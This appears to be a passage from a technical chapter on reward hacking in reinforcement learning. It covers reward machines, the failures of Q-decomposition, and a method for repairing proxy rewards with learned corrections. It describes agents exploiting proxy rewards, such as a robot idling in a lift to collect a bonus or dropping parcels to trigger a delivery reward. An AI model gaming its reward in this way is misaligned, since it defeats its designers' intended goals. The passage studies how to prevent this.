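The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the kind of hacking it should find, so we can't rely on it to detect a kind nobody has noticed. The comparison also has no confidence intervals, so we can conclude little from the small differences between subtracting and constraining.

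### A reward that keeps track of progress

IR³ splits a reward into parts after training, but a designer can also build the parts in from the start. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen and colleagues introduced the *reward machine*, a small diagram of the stages of a task. Events such as "entered the lift" or "delivered the parcel" move the machine between stages, and each stage has its own reward.

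A reward machine can help with the delivery robot that stayed in the lift. The robot's proxy gave a reward of $b$ for every step in the lift, and above $b = 0.2$ the best policy was to stay there. A reward machine could have two stages. In the first, entering the lift gives a reward of $b$ and moves the machine to the second. In the second, the lift gives no reward, while a delivery gives 20 and returns the machine to the first stage. A robot that stays in the lift now receives $b$ only once, so its long-run average reward is zero. A robot that keeps delivering averages $(20+b)/101$ per step, so delivering is better for every positive $b$.

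The bonus can still distort the robot's choice of route. If the building has a ramp that shortens a round to 81 steps, a robot using it averages a reward of $20/81$, or about 0.247, per step. The robot will still prefer the lift if $b$ is above 4.9. The structure of the machine limits how often the robot can collect the bonus, but the bonus is still additive.

Reward machines can also speed up learning. The agent learns a separate table of values for each stage. Because the machine specifies the reward the same move would have received at every stage, one experience can update all the tables. With suitable exploration and step sizes, the agent still converges to the best policy for the machine's reward.

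The machine is only as reliable as the events it receives. If the software records a delivery whenever a parcel leaves the robot's tray, the robot can earn 20 by dropping it on the floor. If the designer leaves out a legitimate order of events, a good delivery may also earn no reward.

### Why separate values can add up to a bad policy

A different decomposition gives each part of the reward its own value function. For example, the delivery robot could learn one value function for future reward from parcels and another for future reward from letters. For each action, the robot adds the two values, then chooses the action with the highest total.

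In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this can go wrong even when the total reward is exactly the sum of the parts. Suppose the robot is at a junction. Going left delivers a parcel and earns 1, going right delivers a letter and earns 1, and either choice ends the task. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the robot there. The discount factor is 0.9.

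If each part learns with ordinary Q-learning, its values are calculated as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that part alone. The parcel part's value for waiting is based on going left next, and the letter part's is based on going right, so both values are 0.9.

| Action | Parcel value | Letter value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

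The robot waits forever and earns nothing. The error comes from taking a separate maximum for each part, because

$$\sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a),$$

and the two sides differ whenever no single action is best for every part.

Russell and Zimdars' remedy is for every part to learn from the action the robot actually takes next, using an established algorithm called Sarsa. Part $j$ moves its estimate towards $r_j + \gamma Q_j(s', a')$, where $a'$ is that action. These targets add up to $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, the target for a single learner with the total reward.

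If each update completely replaces the old estimate, each further wait in the example now multiplies both values of waiting by 0.9. After six waits, their total falls from 1.8 to 0.96, so the robot goes left or right. The robot learns the best policy for the summed reward under the usual conditions for Sarsa, which include enough exploration that gradually fades.

The decomposition helps a designer see which part of the reward favours a bad action, but it doesn't change the objective. If the sum favours short wrong answers over long correct ones, as in the earlier maths experiments, learning each part correctly still leads to short wrong answers.

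### Trusting the hand-written proxy and learning the correction

ODIN and IR³ start with a learned reward and use prior knowledge to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does the opposite. It adds a correction $g$, learned from comparisons, to a hand-written proxy:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Any reward function can be written as a hand-written proxy plus a learned correction, so including the proxy doesn't rule out any reward function. It makes learning easier if the proxy is mostly right and needs correcting for only a few kinds of move.

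A comparison between two options usually doesn't determine which option's reward to correct. Suppose the proxy gives 1.2 to a delivery robot that brushes past people and 1.0 to one that waits, but an annotator prefers the one that waits. Subtracting 0.7 from the first or adding 0.7 to the second would explain the choice equally well. But adding reward for waiting might also make the robot wait when nobody is near.

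The method therefore adds two terms to the usual preference loss. The first penalises any correction to either trajectory when the proxy ranks the pair correctly. The second applies when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, and it penalises a correction only to the preferred trajectory, so training tends to lower the score of the other one. Together, the terms express a belief that designers' rewards are usually too generous in a few places. The method reduces the weights of both terms over successive rounds in case the belief is wrong.

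In each round, the method trains a new policy, compares it with the reference policy, and updates the correction. If the same policy is best under the corrected reward for two rounds in a row, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. If its return were lower, the comparisons would have shown this, and the updated correction would have made a different policy best. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover everything the two policies might do, contain no errors, and judge each trajectory by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. It also assumes that the corrected reward agrees with every comparison. Even then, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

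A second theorem shows that the total return the method loses while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. It assumes that return is a weighted sum of known features, and it covers a version of the method that sometimes explores other policies. The experiments used a version without this exploration, and their simulated annotators occasionally made mistakes, so neither theorem strictly covers the results.

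The experiments compared the repaired reward with five alternatives, including rewards learned entirely from comparisons and corrections learned with the ordinary loss. Each method was run three times in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. After the first round of corrections, no alternative beat the repaired reward in any environment. After the second, it was well ahead of all five except in traffic, where it matched the best alternative. It also led to better policies than the reference policy in all four environments, and results were still competitive when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

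Without the two extra loss terms, performance was lower and less stable because the corrected reward was too high for the reference policy's mistakes. The method also worked when the proxy reward was too low rather than too high. In glucose control, the proxy penalised good treatment for its cost, and the comparisons could correct this. If the reward's structure had ruled out expensive treatment, the comparisons could not have corrected that.

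Repairing a reward doesn't make it safe to optimise indefinitely. When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the final rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in glucose control. As with other learned rewards, longer training can lead to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.
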